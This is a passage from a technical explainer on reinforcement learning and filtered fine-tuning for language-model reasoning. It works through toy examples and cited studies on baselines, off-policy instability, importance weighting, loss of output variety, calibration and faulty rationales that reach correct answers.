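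As before, sampling A also lowers the score of B, the other correct response. Sampling C changes nothing under the filter, which gives it a reward of 0. With a reward of −1, the update lowers C's score and raises each of the others in proportion to that response's current probability. D is more probable than A or B, so its score rises more than theirs.

That one step raises the pass rate from 0.25 to 0.32, but it also raises D's probability from 0.25 to 0.35. D is now the most likely response, so greedy decoding would return a different wrong answer than before. Training on a failed sample gives the model a response to avoid without indicating which response should replace it.

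Combining a success and a failure makes the update more precise. In the last row, their effects on B and D cancel exactly, so the step changes only the scores of the two sampled responses. Under the filter, the same two samples would have lowered B as a side effect of raising A. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that this cancellation between successes and failures is general, though usually partial. In a real network, responses share parameters, so an update also affects responses similar to the sampled ones and is never this local.

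### Questions with no correct sample

If all the samples for a question are wrong, filtering leaves no answers to train on. GRPO gets no signal either, because it subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. When every reward is the same, whether 0 or −1, every difference is 0.

Models often get every sampled answer wrong on hard questions. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, sampling 16 answers to each. Nearly 45% of these groups contained no correct answer early in training, and about 35% contained none at the end. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of questions with no correct answer and performance across training checkpoints. But a weaker model fails more questions anyway, so the correlation can't show that the missing gradient caused the worse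 performance.

With plain rewards of −1 and no baseline, a model that draws only C and D still gets an update, which lowers them and, on average, raises A and B. But the relation between g₊ and g₋ limits how much this can help. The average signal from failures is p/(1 − p) times the signal from successes, which is a third at a pass rate of 0.25 and about a thousandth at 0.001. The noise in each sample doesn't shrink with the signal. At a pass rate of zero, the average gradient over failures is zero and the update is pure noise, which is consistent with Davis and Recht's point that training can't progress without any correct answers.

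That calculation treats each question separately, but failures on many questions can share a defect, and making those failures less likely might then help on all of those questions. Le Roux and colleagues saw something like this on GSM8K, where many of the initial model's failures lacked the required phrase "The answer is". Their method, which trains on failures as well as successes, sharply reduced such responses.

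*NGRPO* (2025) modifies GRPO to recover a gradient from all-wrong groups by adding an imaginary sample with the maximum reward before computing the mean and standard deviation. In a group of eight failures, the mean becomes 1/9 and each failure gets a weight of about −0.33. The extra sample also changes mixed groups. With one success in eight, the weight on the success falls from 2.47 to 1.76, and the weight on each failure goes from −0.35 to −0.50.

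Feng and colleagues' method, LENS, instead penalizes wrong responses according to the model's confidence in them. For a question with one right answer, a wrong response with probability q is penalized by q/(1 − q), so C would get −1 and D −0.33. Because these penalties differ, they don't cancel out when GRPO subtracts the group mean. In a group of Cs and Ds, D gets a positive weight because the model is less confident in it. LENS therefore encourages the model to explore less likely answers, whether or not they are correct.

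*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, drops groups in which every sample is wrong. Its baseline would have lowered the probability of those samples, but the researchers found that dropping the groups worked better.

### Why old failures are dangerous

The calculations so far assume fresh samples. The zero-mean identity fails on old ones, where the average gradient for a response's score is its old probability minus its current one. If training has raised A's probability from 0.20 to 0.40, the average gradient for A's score over the old samples is −0.20, and subtracting a baseline of 0.25 adds 0.05 to the push on A.

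A baseline therefore changes the expected update when the samples come from an older model. Le Roux and colleagues prove that a positive baseline pushes the model being trained away from the older one, while a negative baseline pulls it back. A baseline of c adds −c × KL(μ ‖ π) to the loss, where μ is the older model and π is the one being trained.

Training on successes alone remains stable. Each response's score changes in proportion to the difference between its target probability (0.80 for A and 0.20 for B) and its current probability, so the updates shrink as the model approaches the target. The objective also has an upper bound, because no log-likelihood can exceed zero.

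Pushing down failures has no such limit. With a reward of −1, sample C adds −log π(C) to the objective, which grows without bound as π(C) approaches zero, by about 2.3 for each tenfold drop. If the samples were drawn fresh from the model, the push would fade because the model would seldom write C. But half the samples in a stored file are still C, so every pass over the file pushes its probability down again.

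In the toy model, C's score can fall forever without harming the other responses. In a language model, the same parameters produce all the responses, so changes that keep growing damage them all. Le Roux and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a stored set of 16 samples per GSM8K question, with rewards of 1 and −1 and no correction for the samples' age. Accuracy rose, then collapsed, and by the end most outputs were degenerate. Training on the correct samples alone was stable.

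### Lowering the baseline

One remedy is to give failures less weight. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens as the baseline changes and the old samples stay fixed. With rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline of 0 is the filter and a baseline of 1 learns only from mistakes. Their main theorem gives the distribution that training eventually reaches for each baseline below the average reward. Applied to the four-answer example, where the average reward is 0.25, it gives:

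| Baseline | A | B | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0 (the filter) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the baseline past about 0.12 removes the less likely correct response in this example. Arnal and colleagues prove that the average reward never falls from one round to the next when the baseline is below the average reward. When the baseline equals or exceeds the average reward, training usually ends with a single response. If the baseline exceeds it, the surviving response depends on the starting point, and the result can be worse than the model that generated the samples.

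They then trained Llama 8B on MATH with eight samples per question, rewards of 1 and −1, and new samples every 250 steps. All seven runs collapsed when the baseline was each question's average reward, the usual choice for fresh samples, but all seven remained stable when it was 0.1 lower. Among the stable settings, accuracy tended to improve as the baseline got closer to the average, so the wrong answers were useful as long as they did not have too much weight.

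*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains the remedy differently. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 is the same as leaving it unchanged and adding a small amount of supervised fine-tuning on all the old samples, both right and wrong. The added fine-tuning keeps the model close to the one that produced the samples.

A comparison in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) suggests that the lower baseline has a modest and uneven benefit. In training on old samples, it averaged 48.4 on seven mathematics tests, compared with 46.4 for GRPO, but GRPO did better on the AMC and AIME competition problems.

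### Importance weights and clipping

Another remedy, *importance weighting*, corrects for the age of the samples by multiplying each sample's gradient by the ratio of its current probability to its old one, π(y)/μ(y). For example, a response that the model now writes twice as often counts double. On average, this recovers the update that fresh samples would give.

Suppose training has pushed C's probability down so far that D has taken its place, and the model now gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.08, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.90. The stored samples still have the original proportions. The table shows the average change in each score from one more training step on those samples.

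| Step on the old samples | A | B | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise successes | +0.180 | +0.048 | −0.003 | −0.225 |
| Lower failures, no correction | +0.060 | +0.008 | −0.493 | +0.425 |
| Lower failures, importance weights | +0.073 | +0.009 | −0.001 | −0.081 |
| Lower failures, weights capped at 1 | +0.021 | +0.003 | −0.007 | −0.016 |

Without a correction, lowering the probability of old failures makes the current mistake more likely. Two-thirds of the stored failures are copies of C, which the model now almost never writes, and lowering C's probability mostly raises D's. Importance weighting corrects this by reducing C's weight to 0.01/0.50 = 0.02 and raising D's to 0.90/0.25 = 3.6.

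Full importance weights are too erratic to rely on for long responses, because a response's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. A 1,000-token response has a weight of about 21,000 if each token has become 1% more likely, and about 0.00004 if each has become 1% less likely, so a few samples can dominate an update.

Le Roux and colleagues' method, TOPR, therefore gives every success a weight of 1, as the filter does, and caps each failure's importance weight at 1. Old failures lose weight as the model becomes less likely to produce them, while successes keep their full weight even if they have become unlikely. In a test with 60% failures and a looser limit on the size of each update, training with uncapped importance weights raised the share of bad reasoning from 12% to 31%. TOPR still improved the model under the same conditions.

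PPO and GRPO use *clipping*, which stops an update once a probability has moved too far in the intended direction. With the usual limit of 20%, training would stop raising A at 0.24 and stop lowering C at 0.40. In practice, the limit applies to each token separately. Clipping prevents runaway updates, but it also stops learning until the model draws new samples. In Le Roux and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, PPO made little progress because most samples soon passed the limit.

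TOPR's results seem to conflict with Arnal and colleagues' advice to emphasize successes. Changing the baseline changes the relative weight of successes and failures, and TOPR did best when successes made up only 10–20% of the total weight. Accuracy fell markedly once they exceeded half, and training on successes alone did substantially worse than TOPR. The results probably differ because Arnal and colleagues apply no importance weights, so old failures keep their full weight unless the baseline reduces it. TOPR removes that danger for each sample individually, so it can give failures more weight overall.

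### What a KL penalty changes

A penalty for departing from a reference model puts a lower limit on the probability of failures without using importance weights. It replaces the reward r with r − β × log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], where β is now the strength of the penalty and π_ref is the reference model. As a failure's probability falls, its adjusted reward rises.

In the four-answer example with β = 1, the best compromise is the distribution that exponential weights gave earlier, with 0.38 for A and 0.35 for C. A's adjusted reward is 1 − log(0.38/0.20) = 0.36, and C's is 0 − log(0.35/0.50) = 0.36. B and D have the same value, so subtracting the average adjusted reward gives every sample a weight of zero, whichever model generated it. Training can therefore stop there even on old data.

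Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that, for a broad class of updates without such a penalty, the best policy is a stopping point only if the update uses importance weights for whole responses. With the penalty, the group average is a sufficient baseline. However, their guarantee for learning from a finite set of old samples with that baseline requires the samples to cover every policy the model might adopt. If the baseline is slightly lower, the samples need to cover only one good policy, because the model stays closer to responses in the data.

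## Loss of variety and calibration

Training on successes usually makes a model more likely to answer correctly on the first attempt. It can also leave the model with fewer ways to solve a problem, so further attempts help less and some hard questions become almost impossible for it. Training on failures as well does not always prevent this, particularly when training continues on questions the model already solves. Some researchers report that training on successes makes models overconfident, but their results are mixed.

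### How a correct method disappears

In the four-answer example, the chance that none of eight samples is B, the less likely correct response, is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The chance that the samples include A but not B is about 56%, and in that case the filter keeps only A.

If small fine-tuning steps on A raise its probability to 0.91, B's falls from 0.05 to 0.013. The chance that the next eight samples include B drops from 34% to 10%. Restarting each round from the original model, as STaR does, stops B's probability from falling further, but the fine-tuned model still generates the next set of samples, which seldom includes B.

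Even when the training set contains both responses, chance can eliminate one of them. Suppose the model always answers correctly, giving response A with probability 0.80 and B with probability 0.20, and each round trains it to match exactly the proportions in eight fresh samples of its own answers. B's expected share stays at 0.20, but its actual share varies from round to round until all eight samples are the same response. The probability that two samples differ starts at 0.32 and shrinks by an average of one-eighth per round, so it halves in about five rounds. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, calls this the "collision ratchet" and credits its derivation to Seddik and colleagues.

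Srivastava also fine-tuned GPT-2 on its own text for nine rounds without a checker. In 13,000 words of output, the final model used 24% fewer distinct words than the starting model, so repeated training on a model's own text can remove rare items even without filtering for correctness. But a single measure of variety can be misleading. Two words picked at random from the final model's output were only about half as likely to match as two from the starting model's, because the most common words made up a smaller share of the text.

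Losing B does no harm on the percentage question, because A also gives 12. But B splits a percentage into easy parts, and a model that stops doing this may fail on other questions where direct multiplication goes wrong.

### Training on only correct or only wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained each of two models on correct samples alone, on wrong samples alone, and on both. The models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is specialized in mathematics, and the general-purpose Qwen3-4B. Training used eight samples for each MATH problem. Correct-only training gave each success a reward of 1 and skipped the failures, while wrong-only training gave each failure a reward of −1 and skipped the successes.

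The model being trained generated new samples throughout, so the version trained only on correct answers is closer to REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 than to fine-tuning on a fixed dataset. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including a mixed method that gives correct answers a weight of only 0.1.

| Training samples | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
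|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both, with PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Both, successes weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

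Correct-only training beat the original model on a single attempt in all three tests. But the original model did better once both were given four attempts on MATH, eight on AMC23 and 16 on AIME. On MATH, the share of problems left unsolved after 256 attempts rose from 3.1% to 8.8% with correct-only training. Wrong-only training came within a point of PPO and GRPO on a single attempt at MATH, and did no worse than the original model at 256 attempts. The AIME figures are less reliable because the test has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points.

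Zhu and colleagues also tracked *entropy*, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell quickly in correct-only training, stayed close to its original level in wrong-only training, and fell by an intermediate amount with PPO and GRPO.

The contrast was sharper on Qwen3-4B, which can reason at length in a "thinking mode". The researchers switched this mode off to see whether training would restore the ability. Wrong-only training reached 94.0% on MATH with one attempt and 98.0% with 64, close to the original model's 94.5% and 97.8% in thinking mode. GRPO did about as well. Correct-only training brought no improvement and lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23. Zhu and colleagues conclude that correct-only training strengthens the model's dominant behaviour even when a better one is available.

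### Why failures preserve variety

Their explanation applies the updates from the four-answer example to single tokens instead of whole responses. A correct sample raises the score of each sampled token y in proportion to 1 − π(y) and lowers the scores of all alternatives, right or wrong. A wrong sample does the reverse.

Zhu and colleagues differentiate the probability instead of its logarithm, which multiplies every term by π(y). But their training loss divides by the token's earlier probability, which cancels that factor at the start of an update. The simpler form above therefore describes the actual training steps better, and their conclusions still hold for it.

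Penalizing a wrong answer does little damage to basic language skills, because an ordinary word with probability 0.99 falls by only 0.01 units, while a doubtful calculation step with probability 0.50 falls by 0.50. Training that only penalizes wrong answers also stops changing the model on a question once the model stops answering it incorrectly.

By the zero-mean identity, correct-only and wrong-only training on fresh samples have the same average update, so their different effects must come from the individual steps. In the earlier example, the model always answers correctly, giving response A with probability 0.80 and response B with probability 0.20. Each sample of A raises A's score by 0.20 and lowers B's by the same amount, while each sample of B moves both scores by 0.80 in the opposite direction. These steps average to zero, but a run of them can leave the model almost always giving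 one response. Wrong-only training changes neither score because the model produces no wrong answers to train on.

Random drift of this kind probably explains part of the result. In Zhu and colleagues' runs, correct-only training produced the largest share of training questions for which all eight samples were correct. On those questions, correct-only updates no longer move the model in a useful direction on average.

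Wrong-only training depends on a strong starting model, because it moves probability to the answers that were already likely. Penalizing C first made D the most likely answer, and a weak model may have many such wrong answers to work through. Zhu and colleagues limit their recommendation to models with strong prior knowledge, such as the Qwen models.

They also found that wrong-only training got worse after hundreds of gradient steps, while the mixed method in the last row of the table did not. The mixed method matched PPO's first-attempt score on MATH, stayed within 0.2 points of the original model at 256 attempts, and had the best AIME score at every number of attempts from two up. MaxRL also improved pass@k, but by giving hard questions more weight.

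### When negative weights dominate

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, derive what happens to a correct response that the model did not sample. Its score changes by minus its probability times the sum of the weights on all the samples. Suppose eight samples of the percentage question contain two copies of A, six wrong answers and no B. With a learning rate of 1, B's score changes as follows:

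| Training method | Weight on each success | Weight on each failure | Change in B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 1 | 0 | −0.10 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| GRPO with success weights divided by 10 | 0.17 | −0.58 | +0.16 |
| Wrong answers only | 0 | −1 | +0.30 |

Filtering lowers B's score slightly on most draws, but on the rarer draws that include B, it raises the score much more than wrong-only training does, which makes the averages equal. Wrong-only training raises the score more steadily.

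Yu and colleagues tested the third row of the table on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, along with a version of GRPO that multiplied the success weights by 10. Raising the weight on successes made entropy fall fastest and hurt performance on MATH and AIME when the model was given more than 16 attempts. Lowering the weight gave better pass@k than ordinary GRPO, and about the same pass@k as the original model at 256 attempts.

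But the method was unstable. Of two runs with identical settings, one stayed fairly steady and the other collapsed after about step 78. In the collapsed run, accuracy dropped sharply, and the number of questions with no correct sample swung widely and climbed to more than 110. Two runs are too few to tell how often this happens, but they show that one good run is weak evidence that the method is safe.

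Yu and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer with a high probability can gain more from the general push upward than it loses from its own penalty. But their derivation assumes that all the samples are different. A response with probability 0.50 would normally appear about four times among eight samples, and its penalties would add up. The explanation therefore seems to hold only if the wrong answer happens to be sampled less often than expected, or if shared parameters have some effect that the derivation leaves out.

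They also tested whether more randomness alone would help, by adding an entropy bonus to ordinary GRPO. Entropy rose to about the same level as with reduced success weights, but the model did worse than with ordinary GRPO and often repeated itself. In that comparison, reducing the success weights gave a MATH pass@256 of 94.5, against 92.4 for GRPO. The paper's main results list GRPO at 95.0, so the size of any gain at 256 attempts is uncertain.

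On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, every method fell below the original model at 256 attempts, which supports the caveat about strong starting models. To address the instability, Yu and colleagues multiply the success weights by the average reward in the batch, so that successes count for little early in training and for more as the model improves. Combined with a gradual shift from easy to hard questions, this raised GRPO's score on MATH from 76.5 to 78.3 at one attempt and from 95.0 to 96.5 at 256.

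### Positive-only data or repetition

Models also lose variety when training uses their wrong answers as well as their correct ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes, with rewards of 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. From the fifth pass to the twentieth, average pass@1 on two other mathematics tests, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

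Over the whole run, the share of training questions with at least seven correct samples out of eight grew from 16% to 64%. Chen and colleagues call further work on such questions *overtraining*. Their argument starts from the slope of pass@k with respect to the pass rate,

k × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹.

The slope of pass@256 with respect to the pass rate is about 198 at a pass rate of 0.001 and practically zero at 0.125. A question the model already answers correctly one time in eight therefore has almost nothing left to gain in pass@256, but updates on it can still concentrate the model's probability on fewer answers.

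This slightly overstates the case, because one success in eight does not prove that the pass rate is near one-eighth. At a true pass rate of 0.005, eight samples include a success 4% of the time, and pass@256 is only 0.72. Chen and colleagues allow for this uncertainty in their method, which estimates how much each question could still add to pass@k and skips those with little to add. The method matched or exceeded the original model's pass@256 on all four tests, but its first-attempt scores were lower than those of some competitors.

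To find out which questions cause the damage, they trained separate models on questions with zero, one, four or eight successes out of eight. Training on the questions with no successes raised pass@256 above the original model's on two hard tests, and training on questions with more successes tended to cause larger declines. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of solved questions from the effect of training on correct answers, because questions with no successes supply only failures and those with eight supply only correct answers. As a model masters its training questions, it produces fewer failures, so training on both correct and incorrect answers gradually becomes training on correct ones.

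Stopping early is a better test of the effect of repetition. With the mixed method of Zhu and colleagues, MinervaMath pass@256 was 80.9% for the original model, 79.4% after five passes and 77.9% after 20. Pass@1 rose from 36.0% after five passes to 38.9% after 20. Repetition thus caused some loss of variety even when failures had most of the weight, but it also improved accuracy somewhat.

Positive updates on solved questions can't be the whole cause either. GRPO ignores any group in which all the samples are correct, yet in Chen and colleagues' runs it lowered pass@256 on a 500-problem MATH test from 96.2% to 93.0%. Kruszewski and colleagues saw the same pattern after training a theorem prover with GRPO on 10,000 Lean problems. The trained prover did far better than the original with one attempt per problem, but the original did better with 16. On one test problem, the trained prover wrote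 the same proof 16 times.

The paper's own method can be set anywhere between the forward and the reverse KL divergence. It behaved much like GRPO when set close to the reverse end. A setting nearer the forward end gave the highest pass@256 of all the methods, and only three problems became unsolvable within 256 attempts. Filtered fine-tuning on the original model's samples also minimizes the forward KL, so in theory positive-only training can preserve variety. The comparison did not test this prediction, because the other methods were all forms of reinforcement learning.

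The loss of variety also depends on what the model imitates. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared three versions of the open model Olmo 3 built from the same base model. They drew 16 responses to each prompt and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning. The first version learned to imitate reasoning from two teacher models, and after this stage it had lost 62% of the base model's variety on average over 15 tasks. The second version continued from that stage with fine-tuning on a broader mix of sources, which reduced the loss to 38%. The third version went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and lost 7%.

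The fine-tuning texts came from other models, so these figures don't measure the effect of training a model on its own correct answers. But they show that the same fine-tuning loss can narrow a model's outputs by very different amounts depending on the data. The third version was also much less accurate, scoring 50–61% on GSM8K, compared with 93% for the first version after all its training.

Less accurate models look more varied partly because wrong answers differ from one another. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety among correct answers separately. On mathematics tasks, 57–64% of the lost variety came from correct answers becoming more alike, and the rest came from removing errors. On HumanEval, correct answers becoming more alike accounted for less than 10% of the loss.

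These studies suggest that training only on correct answers speeds up the loss of variety, but does not always cause it, and that variety can also shrink without such training. A single round of training on many distinct samples from the original model should be fairly safe. The risk is highest when a model is trained for many rounds on a few samples from questions it already solves.

### What a fall in pass@k shows

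For any one question, pass@k rises whenever the pass rate rises. If average pass@1 goes up while average pass@256 goes down, the model must have improved on some questions and got worse on others. Suppose training raises one question's pass rate from 0.50 to 0.90 and lowers another's from 0.02 to 0.001. Average pass@1 then rises from 0.26 to 0.45, while average pass@256 drops from 0.997 to 0.61.

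The fall matters much more to someone who can check many attempts and keep the best, as with Lean proofs, than to a user who sees only one response. It also affects the next round of filtered fine-tuning. With eight samples, the chance of finding a correct answer to the harder question drops from 15% to 0.8%, so the question is likely to drop out of the training set.

Some researchers have also taken falling pass@k as evidence that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities. Chen and colleagues object that the average hides gains on some questions and losses on others. They found that some questions the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, while a larger number of previously solvable questions were no longer solved. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model with a 0.002 chance of solving a question on each attempt will still fail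 all 256 attempts about 60% of the time.

A high pass@256 doesn't prove ability either, because the grader checks only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts. A model's lower score at high k may therefore partly reflect fewer lucky guesses. Some of the gain at one attempt may come from better formatting, since the original model's scores rose on every test when Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box in the response.

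### Confidence in wrong answers

A model is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the answers it rates at 0.8 are correct. *EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) argues that STaR-style training damages calibration because the model never sees wrong answers marked as wrong. The paper measures confidence by asking the model whether its answer is correct, then dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

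The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, with larger groups given more weight. If a group has an average confidence of 0.9 and 60% of its answers are correct, its gap is 0.3. A second measure, *AUROC*, is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

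Their method, also called EPICAR, turns failures into training data without pushing their probability down. Correct samples serve as examples to imitate, as in STaR. In addition, every sample becomes a self-assessment exercise in which the model sees the question and its own response and learns to answer "yes" or "no". After three rounds on MATH, the results were:

| Model | Calibration error: original | STaR | EPICAR | AUROC: original | STaR | EPICAR |
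|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.525 | 0.491 | 0.573 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 | 0.555 | 0.562 | 0.568 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 | 0.544 | 0.570 | 0.595 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 | 0.408 | 0.430 | 0.637 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 | 0.676 | 0.765 | 0.835 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 | 0.727 | 0.710 | 0.797 |

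STaR did not consistently worsen calibration in Yeom and colleagues' results, although they describe the effect as consistent. Calibration error rose on three models, by a large amount only on Qwen-3-4B, and fell slightly on the other three. AUROC improved on four of the six. STaR changed accuracy by less than half a point on all three Llama models, so those runs are a weak test of what successful self-training does to confidence.

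The case for using failures is stronger. On all six models, EPICAR was better than STaR at ranking correct answers above wrong ones by confidence, as measured by AUROC. It was also more accurate on five of them and had a lower calibration error on the four largest. Better ranking helps when a program combines several answers by vote and gives confident ones more weight. With this kind of voting on 500 MATH problems, an 8-billion-parameter EPICAR model needed ten samples to match the STaR model's result with 30.

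The ranking carried over to new questions better than the confidence values did. On GSM8K, which the models had not trained on, Qwen-3-8B had a higher AUROC with EPICAR than with STaR (0.722 versus 0.678), but its calibration error was also higher (0.364 versus 0.215).

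## Faulty reasoning in correct answers and sound steps in failed ones

Filtered fine-tuning judges each sample only by its final answer, so it reinforces bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer and discards the sound steps in failed attempts. The bad reasoning fades with training if good steps are much more likely than bad ones to lead to a correct answer. To reduce both problems, researchers have tried judging each step separately, which is expensive to do accurately.

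### Lucky guesses

The number of false positives depends largely on how easy the answer is to guess. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so random guessing is right 20% of the time. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 30% of its samples, always reaching the right answer, and in the other 70% writes an empty rationale and guesses. Its pass rate is

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44.

Lucky guesses make up 0.14 of this 0.44, or 32% of the samples the filter keeps. Zelikman and colleagues note that simple cues, such as how close an option is in meaning to the question, can raise accuracy to about 30% without any reasoning. The table shows how the share of lucky guesses varies by question type.

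| Type of question | Chance that a guess is right | Pass rate | Lucky guesses among kept samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 0.65 | 54% |
| Five options, using simple cues | 30% | 0.51 | 41% |
| Five options, guessing at random | 20% | 0.44 | 32% |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.2% |

Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as limited on tasks where a model has a high chance of guessing the correct answer, and they leave open how to filter out bad reasoning on those tasks. The problem was much smaller in their addition experiments, where a faulty calculation nearly always gave a wrong sum.

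### Faulty rationales in STaR

On CommonsenseQA, the researchers found six kinds of faulty rationale that ended in the right answer. Some rationales restated what the question asked for and simply asserted that the chosen option matched, while others built the answer into the restatement. Some gave no reason, and others made a claim about the person in the question when a general fact was needed.

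In a fifth kind, the model gave a true but irrelevant statement. One question asked where a small dog would be barking after a squirrel ran home. The model observed that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded the answer was "tree".

The sixth kind came from runs whose training prompts included some hints, which taught the model that the hinted option was always right. When asked where a man might be waiting for his wife to arrive from France, the model argued for the airport but then answered "train station", the option in the answer key.

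These examples show that bad rationales pass the filter, but Zelikman and colleagues did not count how often. They did find some evidence that training improved the rationales overall. They took 50 questions that the model answered correctly both before and after STaR training, and asked 20 crowdworkers to each rank the rationales for ten of them. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the earlier one than the reverse.

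The crowdworkers also preferred STaR's rationales to human-written ones, but this is weak evidence of the rationales' quality because many of the human explanations were careless. One, about rivers flowing through valleys, appeared more than 400 times in the dataset. The crowdworkers were also judging how well a rationale justified a given answer, not whether the model had relied on that reasoning.

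When Zelikman and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, the model reached more correct answers through faulty reasoning. This did the clearest harm in the addition task, where the written calculations became nonsensical and the model stopped improving.

But Yuan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and improved most of their models. The GSM8K answers were hard to guess, and their program also discarded samples with faulty arithmetic. A high temperature is probably less harmful when a program checks some of the reasoning.

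### How the filter can favour sound reasoning

Filtering reduces the share of faulty rationales if they reach the right answer less often than sound ones. If a sound rationale ends in the right answer with probability a and a faulty one with probability b, filtering multiplies the ratio of sound to faulty rationales by a/b. In the guessing example, a = 1 and b = 0.2, so the ratio grows fivefold. If the model copies the new proportions exactly and is given new questions in each round, the share of sound rationales rises from 30% to 68%, then 91%, then 98%.

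Reusing the same questions can break this pattern. If the model memorizes lucky guesses together with their questions, those guesses pass every time and remain 32% of the kept samples.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for GRPO. The proof assumes that a is greater than b and that each group contains both right and wrong answers and enough samples for a stable average. Sound rationales then get a positive weight on average, and unsound ones get a negative weight.

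In the guessing example, the average weights are +1.13 for sound rationales and −0.48 for guesses. A lucky guess still gets +1.13, the same as a sound rationale. The average for guesses is negative only because each failed guess gets −0.89.

The first assumption is easy to meet, because Wen and colleagues define a sound rationale as one that is logically accurate and complete. But the theorem treats all unsound rationales as one group. Suppose the model also has a shortcut that works on 60% of the training questions. When the overall pass rate is 44%, GRPO gives this shortcut a positive average weight, so it can become more common and displace plain guessing. If a shortcut works on every training question, neither GRPO nor a filter can distinguish it from sound reasoning.

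Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K, a version of pass@k that also requires the rationale to be correct, to measure reasoning separately from answers. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged the rationales, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. By this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B, a model trained with a variant of GRPO, beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

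This supports the suspicion that lucky answers inflate a base model's pass@k. The judge counts incomplete rationales as incorrect, so it may also favour the fuller style of a model trained to reason. DAPO trains on failures as well as successes, so the result is only indirect evidence about filtered fine-tuning.

### When final answers are enough to learn the steps

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse training on correct samples alone, one step at a time. In their theory, the model already has all the skills it needs and must learn which one to use at each step. The checker sees only the final result. For any choice at any step, they define the *task-advantage ratio*:

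ρ = P(correct answer | this choice) / P(correct answer | any other choice).

Training raises the score of a choice when ρ is above 1 and lowers it when ρ is below 1. The expected change is proportional to

P(choice | correct answer) × [1 − P(choice)] × (1 − 1/ρ),

which simplifies to P(choice | correct answer) − P(choice). A choice therefore gains whenever it is more common among the kept samples than among all samples. In the two-step RL-STaR example, a chain passes with probability 0.6 after a right step and 0.4 after a wrong one, so ρ = 1.5 and wrong steps fade.

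The main theorem requires that, at every step, the right choice has a ratio above 1 by at least a fixed margin and every wrong choice has a ratio below 1. This must hold for the starting model and for any model that makes the right choices at least as often. Under these conditions, training reaches near-perfect accuracy, and the number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. It also grows quickly if the starting model seldom makes the right choices.

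The advantage of a correct step over a wrong one depends on how often the model recovers from mistakes. If it recovers from each wrong step with probability 0.5, choosing the correct step makes success twice as likely, however long the solution is. If that probability is 0.8, the correct step makes success only 1.25 times as likely.

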